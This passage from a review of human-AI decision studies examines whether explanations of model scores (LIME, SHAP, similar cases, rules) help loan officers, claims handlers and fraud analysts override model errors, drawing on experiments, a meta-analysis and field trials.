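Each participant saw two types of explanation, a LIME display and a pair of similar people from the training data, with both the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The published counts for the income task make it possible to work out a and b:

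| Explanation | Right predictions overridden (a) | Wrong predictions corrected (b) | b/a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | 9 of 65 (14%) | 7 of 39 (18%) | 1.3 | 60.6% |
| Two similar people | 6 of 65 (9%) | 15 of 39 (38%) | 4.2 | 71.1% |

The model was right on 62.5% of these cases, so b/a had to exceed 1.7. It did with the similar cases but not with the chart. With the chart, participants who had no firm view tended to defer to the model. A few others focused so much on one bar they disagreed with that they abandoned a correct answer, even though the model had given the same one.

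Nearly all the benefit of the similar cases came from warning participants that the model does badly on people like the one in question. For 13 of the 39 wrong predictions, the model had also been wrong about both of the similar people. Participants answered 11 of those 13 correctly, but only 4 of the other 26. When the model's prediction was right, it was never wrong about both similar people. This suggests that Fok and Weld set their condition too narrowly, because an explanation can help by showing where the model tends to fail, even if it doesn't let the reviewer check the answer.

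The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from 13 people. The researchers also deliberately picked extra cases that the model got wrong. On ordinary data the model was right 80.8% of the time, which puts the bar at 4.2. With the same a and b, the participants would only have tied with the model.

Also, no one saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the overreliance in the LIME condition may have come from the prediction rather than the chart. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this problem by revealing information in stages, which separates the effect of the prediction from that of its explanation.

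### Evidence for and against each option

All the explanations so far justify an answer the model has already given. Miller (2023) argues against this approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* because a recommendation fixes the reviewer's attention on one option and the explanation then gives reasons to accept it. He would prefer software that usually makes no recommendation and shows the evidence for and against whichever options the reviewer wants to consider.

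For the patient with the broken hip, the screen might list the second fall as evidence for the longer stay and good progress in walking as evidence against it, then list the evidence for and against a shorter stay. The doctor would decide. Since she would have no recommendation to override, the insurer would compare her accuracy with the model's.

Miller bases this on research into how experts think, including a study of trainee anesthetists. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who clung to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. An explanation that only defends the recommendation gives a reviewer little help in finding evidence against it.

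Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options takes more work than accepting or rejecting one. He thinks the approach suits infrequent, high-stakes decisions, and that recommendations may remain the better choice for decisions at scale. A disputed stay in a clinic might therefore qualify, but a queue of small consumer loans probably wouldn't.

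The nearest test comes from fact-checking, not from claims or credit. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and online workers judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. When the workers decided these 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%.

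When the researchers then showed workers the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning for the hard sentences, the workers relied on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found did not cause overreliance, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This fits Miller's argument, although the AI gathered evidence on a single question and did not set out a case for each option.

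The formula helps explain why a person could add something here. For a person to improve on the AI's results, b/a would have to exceed 7.1 across all the sentences, but only 1.5 on the 280 hard ones. As the workers gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them toward an answer began to do harm. Loan officers and claims handlers have far more practice than these workers had, so a trial with newcomers may overstate how much an explanation will help experienced reviewers.

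### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

The best reason to expect a reviewer to outperform a good model is that the reviewer may have information the model lacks. For example, a loan officer might learn that an electrician applying for a loan has her former employer as her main client. This is soft information that could not be calculated from the application form.

Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will overrule it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes such cases in a formal account of when people and AI together do better than either alone. The person and the AI must make different errors, so that one can correct the other. Then the combination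 can do better even when people show some automation bias.

An explanation can help a little here by showing the loan officer whether the model has already taken into account what she knows. The news about the former employer bears directly on the main reason for the denial if "short trading history" heads the list, but matters less if card balances do. She can use the explanation this way without checking the model's forecast.

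A relevant fact still has to be strong enough to change the decision. The electrician's 14% default risk is not far above the bank's 10% break-even point. By Bayes' rule, a fact would lower her risk to 10% if it were about 1.5 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. For an applicant at 30%, it would have to be nearly four times as common. Few loan officers can know these ratios, and a good story can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is.

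Reviewers can also believe they have a decisive outside fact, or "broken leg", when they don't. In the first row of the table of 2,000 claims, the reviewer may have had such a fact for every one of the 60 errors she corrected, but she still did worse than the model because of her 170 other overrides.

Many reviewers have no soft information. A claims handler who sees only the extracted summary is missing the same information as the model. No explanation of the score will reveal it, though a phone call to the clinic might.

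Finally, a better model can make people worse at correcting it. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a pattern they called a "dominance trap", in which the AI outperformed the humans so strongly that they became less willing to intervene. Lending and claims may differ from medicine, but a loan officer who has found the model right month after month has less and less reason to ask applicants about their clients, and if she doesn't ask, she has no soft information to add.

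## Experiments with ordinary people judging loan decisions

An explanation can help a loan officer only if she looks at it. Researchers have tested whether people look at explanations and whether they then judge loan applications better. They recruited participants mainly from the general public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Few had ever decided a real application, but there were thousands of them, and the researchers randomly assigned them to different screens, so a clear difference between groups is good evidence that the screens caused it.

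### Choosing whether to look

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Rand (2026) writes in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that each of the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants who wanted $10,000 for living expenses. Participants saw each applicant's income, family size, race and gender. A model rated one applicant in each pair as less than 10% likely to default and the other as more than 90% likely. Participants could follow the model and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and a randomly drawn participant's answers determined whether the lender approved them.

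In the experiment, one group of participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while the other received $1 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study. Many participants could also choose whether to see the model's risk scores and, separately, an explanation of them.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Tying the bonus to repayment made participants more likely to look at the scores and 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

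Laziness can't account for that pattern, because a lazy participant would have skipped the scores too. Chan's explanation is willful ignorance. Someone who learns that the model marked an applicant down for her race has to choose between a dollar and a clear conscience, while someone who doesn't look can keep both. The details fit. The gap between the two bonus groups was about 10 points when the offer of an explanation drew attention to fairness. It faded when the offer presented the explanation as purely financial, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the applicants' race and gender. (The plan Chan registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), used odd and even phone numbers for this.)

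Other people seem to recognize deliberate ignorance as a tactic. Chan let participants pay a little to reduce someone else's bonus. They docked 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

The bonus accounts for only a small part of the skipping, since many participants on fixed pay also skipped the explanation. If a bank's loan officers have to click to see explanations, they may leave a large share unread regardless of how they are paid.

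### Overriding a biased model

In Chan's plan, people who saw an explanation saw one of three versions. The first described in vague terms how the model worked, the second added SHAP values for the applicant's finances, and the third also included SHAP values for race and gender.

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both applicants. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the model's accuracy did not account for the change, so they apparently objected to how the model reached its forecast.

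This makes the overrides hard to score. The electrician's bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €9,000 on a default, so lending to someone with a 90% default risk would lose €8,000 on average. If the 90% is accurate, these overrides would count as underreliance in a study that scores only whether forecasts are right or wrong, but a bank that doesn't want its model to use race at all would see them as the review working as intended. Roughly three in four participants who learned of the bias still followed the model.

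The explanation in this experiment also made the bias unusually easy to see, because it named race and gender. A model that uses neither can still treat groups differently through proxies, which are inputs that correlate with race or gender, such as a postcode. A loan officer who saw "postcode" on a SHAP chart would then have to make the connection themselves, and Chan's results don't show how many people would do so.

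### What an explanation is worth to someone with inside knowledge

Chan's second experiment, which did not concern fairness, tested whether explanations help a reviewer tell if the model has already taken into account something the reviewer knows. This matters when the reviewer has soft information.

Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The model had labeled the loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason for the label. Chan used a standard procedure in which a randomly drawn price decides whether the participant buys, so nobody gains by understating what the explanation is worth to them. Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate, and again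 said how much they would pay for the explanation.

The free information makes the explanation more useful. A participant who knows that the gap was harmless can largely ignore the label if the gap produced it, but not if something else did, such as heavy debts. Only the explanation shows what produced the label. Yet the average price people were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. Perhaps they felt that they no longer needed the explanation once they knew about the certificate.

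When Chan walked participants through the reasoning, the price they would pay for an explanation rose by 23.7% instead. This is encouraging for banks because a short tutorial is cheap. It also suggests that loan officers who learn that the electrician's main client is her former employer may not think on their own to check whether "short trading history" was behind the score. However, the experiment measured how much money people would pay, and getting an explanation usually takes a loan officer time rather than money.

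### Finding errors in credit decisions

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has published the largest test of whether explanations help people find mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed each of 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit card applications. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for every correct answer. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors.

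These participants took the role of applicants rather than reviewers. The researchers asked them to imagine they were the applicant and to treat the facts in the profile as true.

Two of the five decisions were correct and three were wrongful denials. In one denial, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low card use. In the third, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

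Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, in letters reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). The simplest listed all six pieces of data available to the algorithm, such as income and late payments, next to the average for past applicants and the source of each figure. It did not show which ones the algorithm had used. The second kind listed only the data the algorithm had used, how important each piece was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. For one denied applicant, this list was a single line about debt collection accounts. The third kind combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule that had produced the decision.

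The table gives the share of correct answers for the group that saw the list of data, and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the other groups:

| Decision | List of data | Inputs used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct denial | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denial based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Denial based on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
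| Denial that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |

Details about how the algorithm worked made people worse at spotting faulty logic. They made people only 2 points better at spotting wrong data, an error that more than nine in ten participants caught in every group. Wrong data was the only one of the three errors that people could check directly, by comparing the letter with the profile. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people check the answer.

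In the last case, where the algorithm's logic was faulty, nearly half of those who saw the list accepted the denial of someone earning £280,000, compared with more than two-thirds of those who also saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had applied it correctly and did not ask whether it made sense. They present this as a hypothesis, since the experiment did not test why people answered as they did. Alternatively, the list may have drawn attention to the right fact by placing the applicant's income beside an average of about £43,000.

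In the groups that saw the extra detail, about 84% of people could name the most important input, compared with 67% in the group that saw only the list. They were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to feel confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and 12 to 16 points more likely to say they had enough information. Yet they challenged the algorithm less often when it was wrong. A bank that tested its explanations by asking staff whether they were clear could therefore easily choose the worst one.

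With the list, participants challenged about 5% of correct decisions (a in the earlier formula) and 73% of wrong ones (b). With the rule added, a stayed at 5% and b fell to 61%. Both groups did far better than the algorithm, but only because the researchers had made it wrong three times out of five. If a and b stayed the same, the first group would outperform a model only if the model was right less than about 94% of the time, and the second group only if it was right less than about 92% of the time. In practice, people who rarely met an error would probably look less carefully.

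The design limits what a lender can learn from the experiment. Every group received some explanation, because the researchers thought it would reveal little to have people judge decisions they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the explanations was better than none. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. A participant who thought that a debt collection account outweighed a high income was marked wrong, though a reasonable person could hold that view.

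The third is the choice of applicants. An applicant knows whether a debt collector has ever pursued her, while a loan officer usually has only the credit bureau's record, which the model also used. A bank can therefore infer little about what its staff would catch from the 92% who caught the wrong data. The results on faulty logic probably apply better to loan officers, since they would also have to judge whether the rule suits the person, but they would know more than applicants about which facts predict default.

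### Styles of explanation and reliance

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, put 288 participants closer to the loan officer's position by having them approve or reject eight loan applications. Some had no help. Others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The remaining four groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: three similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone first practiced on eight other applications and learned the right answer after each one. In the main round, each correct answer earned 12 pence.

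Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it didn't. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict threshold for significance (p below 0.01), and no style of explanation met it for overall accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest, at 0.0149. Cau and Spano nevertheless write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. An exploratory analysis gives this claim some support, but it also suggests that the benefit was smaller when the AI was right. Here too, the clearer explanation was not the more useful one, as participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

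The AI was right on five of the eight applications, or 62.5%. Participants who saw its predictions, with or without an explanation, were right only 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. They followed 69% of its right predictions and 77% of its wrong ones.

The AI's stated confidence seems to have had much more influence than any explanation:

| Stated confidence | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
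|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

The AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases but on three of the four low-confidence ones, so its confidence, normally a sensible guide to which predictions to follow, was misleading in this set. Cau and Spano had chosen the cases to separate confidence from correctness, and had included extra errors to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. Participants could not know this, and the screen gave the AI's accuracy as 83%, which was its result on a larger set of applications.

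The confidence figure may also have misled people about the model's accuracy. It was a measure of the model's uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the low values lay between 9% and 43%. Someone who read 9% as the chance that a yes-or-no prediction was right should have chosen the opposite answer. A lender that shows such a number next to an explanation needs to make sure that reviewers know what it means, because misreading it could easily cancel out any benefit from the explanation.

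With only eight applications, one or two odd cases can shift all these percentages, and the 72% in the table comes from a single application. But the experiment is a clear warning that people can see a prediction, an explanation and a confidence score and still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied why an explanation might make people accept bad advice. Their 200 participants judged whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. The task was not about lending, but like a credit decision, it involved drawing a yes-or-no conclusion from a table of facts. About half the participants saw a SHAP explanation with the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time.

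Over twelve cars, the average participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so consulting the AI did slightly more harm than good. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. When the researchers controlled for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches.

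The experiment randomly assigned only the explanation, so the links between transparency, trust, responsibility and switching are correlations among participants' own ratings and choices. People who already trusted the AI may simply have rated it as more transparent. Seeing an explanation had a much weaker correlation with the number of harmful switches, only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. It is still plausible that a loan officer would feel a bad decision was the system's fault if the screen gave reasons.

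An earlier paper, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), studied how LIME explanations affect people's beliefs and the way they process information. A later published version found that explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts in an investment task, and sometimes led to worse decisions. If the same happens in lending, a loan officer who sees "short trading history" listed first in the explanations every day may come to weigh it more heavily herself, in which case her judgment would no longer be an independent check on the model's.

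Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study of another kind of explanation, the outcome that the AI predicted for a loan. The study gave early hints of overreliance.

### Online participants and working loan officers

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers knew, or at least defined, the right answer and changed one part of the screen at a time. A bank can rarely do either with its own files. If adding a rule makes thousands of attentive, paid adults worse at noticing that a decision is unreasonable, a bank has good reason to test that rule before showing it to staff.

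The participants lacked much of a loan officer's experience and information. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They could not phone the applicant or make use of anything they knew about the local economy, so a study like this could not show any benefit from combining an explanation with soft information. (Chan's second experiment supplied some private information, but the researcher had made sure it was relevant.) Experience might also make people more resistant to a persuasive explanation, or more used to clicking past it. Studies of professionals are needed to find out which.

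Small stakes probably distort the results too, though the direction is unclear. A perfect score in Cau and Spano's main round earned 96 pence. People may not bother to study a counterfactual for 12 pence, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance in their maze experiments when they paid more for right answers. This would suggest that low pay makes explanations look less useful than they are. In Chan's experiment, however, the participants with more to gain from repayment were the ones who avoided explanations. The kind of incentive may matter as much as its size. A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to check the model, while a bonus for repayment can give them a reason to avoid learning why it rates one applicant above another.

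Participants also lost the same 12 pence whether they approved a bad loan or rejected a good one, although approving a bad loan costs a lender far more.

The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a model that a lender had tested and put into use would be. It was wrong on 60% of decisions in the FCA experiment, 50% in the car study and 37.5% in Cau and Spano's. Researchers set the error rate this high because a participant who sees only eight cases might otherwise never see an error. A loan officer might see one wrong recommendation in twenty, and would have far less reason to watch for errors.

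None of these participants judged an insurance claim. Claims often include letters and reports that a person can read and check, so explanations that point to these documents could work better than the ones tested here.

### The pooled effect of explanations

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so its result depends less on the cases or participants in any one of them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people had to choose between two answers. The studies come from many fields, so the result is an average across tasks and not an estimate for lending.

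Haag measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes studies with different scales comparable. People given an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would outscore one from the second about 64% of the time.

That figure combines the benefit of the explanation with the benefit of the prediction itself. A better measure of what explanations add is the difference between people who saw the prediction with an explanation and people who saw only the prediction. This difference was 0.09 standard deviations across 7,706 participants (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A person with an explanation would beat a person without one about 52.5% of the time. In a study where scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explanations would add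 a little over one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment or from dropping participants after the fact. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. A standard test showed no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

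The kind of explanation did not make a clear difference:

| Explanation | Effect compared with AI output alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Of the three types of explanation, only feature attribution has an effect distinguishable from zero. That doesn't make it the best choice, because the intervals for the other two include effects just as large, and the differences between the three could easily be chance. Haag concludes that the type of explanation can't account for the differences between studies, and suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more. This is a reasonable guess, and Fok and Weld's comparison of mazes with loan decisions gives it some support, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

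Results varied between studies, but when Haag removed five unusual estimates, most of the variation disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.10. The small average therefore doesn't seem to result from many large successes offsetting equally large failures. Opposite effects could still offset each other within a study, because Haag pooled only the share of right answers. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow the AI can raise that share if the AI is usually right.

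The analysis covers only choices between two answers, so it can't show whether explanations help a claims handler set an amount. It also doesn't measure how long decisions took. Some of the groups that saw the AI's output without an explanation were shown its confidence, which may have given them part of what an explanation is supposed to provide. Those groups are probably the right comparison for a bank that already shows its loan officers a risk score.

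## Experiments with loan officers and fraud analysts

Loan officers and fraud analysts know which facts tend to matter, and they have seen models fail. They are also expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have often had to study only one company or a few reviewers.

### Evaluators at a microloan company

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about an applicant, whether the evaluators worked with a machine, and whether they saw an explanation of its output. They compared defaults under joint decisions with defaults when the machine decided alone.

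Human evaluators significantly reduced the default rate when they had both extra information and an explanation, but neither alone helped them improve on the machine's results. Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking", in which evaluators who noticed a new fact connected it with others they had overlooked and sometimes found a mistake by the machine. The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions.

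For example, if the explanation for the electrician's application lists "short trading history" first, the loan officer has a reason to check the file to see whom the electrician has been trading with. She will find the former employer only if the file includes a list of clients, and without the explanation she might have no reason to read that list.

### More accurate overrides, but hardly more of them

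In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) also varied the amount of information and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale, which gave four conditions. Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that evaluators first decided each application on their own, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The final decisions were better than the evaluators' or the algorithm's alone. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this held in all four conditions.

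This seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which evaluators added value only when they had both extensive information and an explanation. What the researchers measured may partly explain the difference. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that working together reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that went bad. That kind of improvement barely changes the default rate. Suppose an algorithm approves 800 applicants and 40 of them default, a rate of 5%. If evaluators approve 20 good borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, the rate falls only to 4.9%, even though 20 more people have received loans they can repay. Making evaluators commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation may also have kept their judgment more independent.

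Showing the rationale did not substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and evaluators override it 60 times. If 20 of those overrides correct an error and 40 create one, the joint decisions are right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone. If 40 correct an error and 20 create one, the joint decisions are right 92% of the time. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a bank that monitored only that rate would miss the difference.

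Lu says that the algorithm in the experiment was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small set of cases, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues found that when evaluators thought differently from the algorithm, there was more disagreement but joint decisions were no better.

Evaluators did benefit from "self-contradiction", where the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent with each other. In an invented example, a screen recommends denying the electrician's loan while listing "steady income" in her favor and "irregular income" against her. Evaluators were more likely to override the algorithm when they saw contradictions, and those overrides were more likely to be right.

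This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help a loan officer even though it doesn't let her check whether the applicant will repay. A contradictory rationale was apparently a useful warning sign for these evaluators, although Fok and Weld doubted that looking for flaws in a model's reasoning would help much. But the experiment varied whether evaluators saw the rationale, not how contradictory it was, so contradictory cases may have been unusual in other ways that made the algorithm's errors easier to spot.

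Lu's summary reports that the rationale increased the value of working together when evaluators had rich information about the applicant but reduced it when they had little. A plausible reason is that an evaluator with only a few facts has nothing to check the rationale against, so she can be persuaded by it but can't tell when it is wrong. A bank that replaces the full file with a short summary and a list of reasons could therefore make worse decisions than if it provided the summary alone.

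Rich information is useful only if it reveals something about the applicant. In another field experiment that Lu describes, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applications written with a language model's help from zero to 75%. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. At 60–75%, the applications were so similar in style that evaluators learned less from them. They put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve, access to credit narrowed, and the loan portfolio performed worse. Since many applicants now have such tools, the advantage loan officers get from reading an applicant's own words may already be shrinking.

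How a lender describes the reviewer's job may also affect the review. Lu and other colleagues told some microloan evaluators that they, not the AI, had primary authority over the decision. These evaluators processed information more deeply and were more discerning about the AI's recommendations. Their decisions were no less effective, but Lu doesn't say in the summary that they were better.

### Fraud analysts who did best without the model

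The fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* work much like loan officers who see only referrals. An online retailer's model scores each card payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system approves payments that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3%). Analysts review the payments in between, plus a small number that other rules flag.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, three professional analysts reviewed past payments from this middle band. The researchers already knew which payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment details and the customer's history, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six inputs, with those that made fraud look more likely in red and those that made it look less likely in green.

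| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

Analysts were slowest and most accurate when they saw no output from the model. Seeing the model's score saved them 15 seconds per payment but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to about chance level. The explanations seemed to recover between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy.

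The evidence for both differences in accuracy is weak. The drop caused by the score had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the study's threshold of 0.10 but not at the usual 0.05. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant at either threshold. The first two rows are each based on only 200 payments.

Analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive. It used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so citing that input couldn't help analysts tell one case from another.

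### Repeating the study with realistic costs

The researchers had chosen a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, whereas the real share in the middle band was about 15%. They had also treated every mistake as equally bad. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) changed both in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They brought back the same three analysts, gave them new payments with the real fraud rate, and increased the sample to 500 payments per condition. The analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work.

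The main measure was now the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent payment cost three times its value, to allow for the refund, the lost goods, card company penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. For blocking a legitimate payment, the researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future business was worth three times the payment. This gave an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value. With these costs, blocking a payment makes sense once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%.

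The experiment also included two sham explanations. One showed randomly chosen inputs, and the other showed facts that could not matter, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 |
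| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 58 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster and nearly 6 percentage points more accurate, but it did not appreciably reduce the retailer's losses. Analysts who saw it blocked fewer legitimate payments but still missed about half the fraud, which is the more expensive mistake. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table, while missing all the fraud.

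Analysts who saw the score saved 28 seconds per payment, mostly because they asked for fewer second opinions. They referred 5.9% of payments to a senior colleague when they saw only the data and 2.2% when they also saw the score. The researchers counted each referral as an extra ten minutes, so fewer referrals account for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Whether this is good for the retailer depends on whether the analysts' greater confidence was justified.

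Explanations did not significantly change revenue lost, accuracy or referrals compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds. Analysts caught less fraud with every explanation, real or sham, than with the score alone. These differences weren't significant for the real explanations, which is unsurprising since 500 payments included only about 75 frauds. The pattern should still concern a retailer considering such a tool.

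When the explanations were shams, analysts rated the information on screen much lower and felt less sure of their decisions than with real explanations, but their decisions were about as good. With real explanations, they felt surer than with the score alone but decided no better. The FCA experiment found a similar mismatch between people's confidence and the quality of their decisions.

All three analysts worked through the conditions in the same order, starting with the data and ending with the sham explanations. This is a weakness because by the end they may have learned to ignore explanations of any kind, which would make the sham ones look less harmful than they are. The experiment also can't show how other analysts would have reacted, although these three were everyone available for the job at that retailer.

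### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to their more realistic design. They changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each change, but the published error rates allow a rough check. The middle column below estimates how accurate the analysts in the first study would have been if 15% of payments had been fraudulent instead of 50%, assuming they made each kind of mistake at the same rate.

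| What analysts saw | First study, 50% fraud | First study, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second study, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |

The fraud rate explains why analysts who saw only the data performed best in the first study. They caught more fraud than the others, and catching fraud affects accuracy much more when half the payments are fraudulent. At the real fraud rate, they would have been less accurate than the analysts with explanations.

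But the fraud rate doesn't explain why the benefit of explanations disappeared. After the adjustment, explanations in the first study still look 6 to 8 points better than the score alone. Applying the second study's costs doesn't remove the advantage either. If all payments had been worth the same, analysts in the first study would have lost about 14% of revenue with the score alone and about 12% with an explanation.

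The result for the group that saw only the score rose by 10 points between the studies, while the other four rows differ by less than 3. Explanations looked useful in the first study because analysts did unusually badly without them on one set of 200 payments, which could easily have been bad luck. The option to refer difficult payments may also have helped, but it was available in every condition of the second study.

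In the second study, the score improved accuracy and speed but not the financial result. Judging it by accuracy alone would have made it look like a success.

Both studies tested only cases with scores in the middle band, where the model's output was already inconclusive. An analyst learns little from seeing that a payment scored 560 rather than 540, and may not learn much more from an explanation of the score. Scores and explanations might be more useful to a reviewer who sees cases from the whole range, including those where the model's recommendation is confident but wrong.

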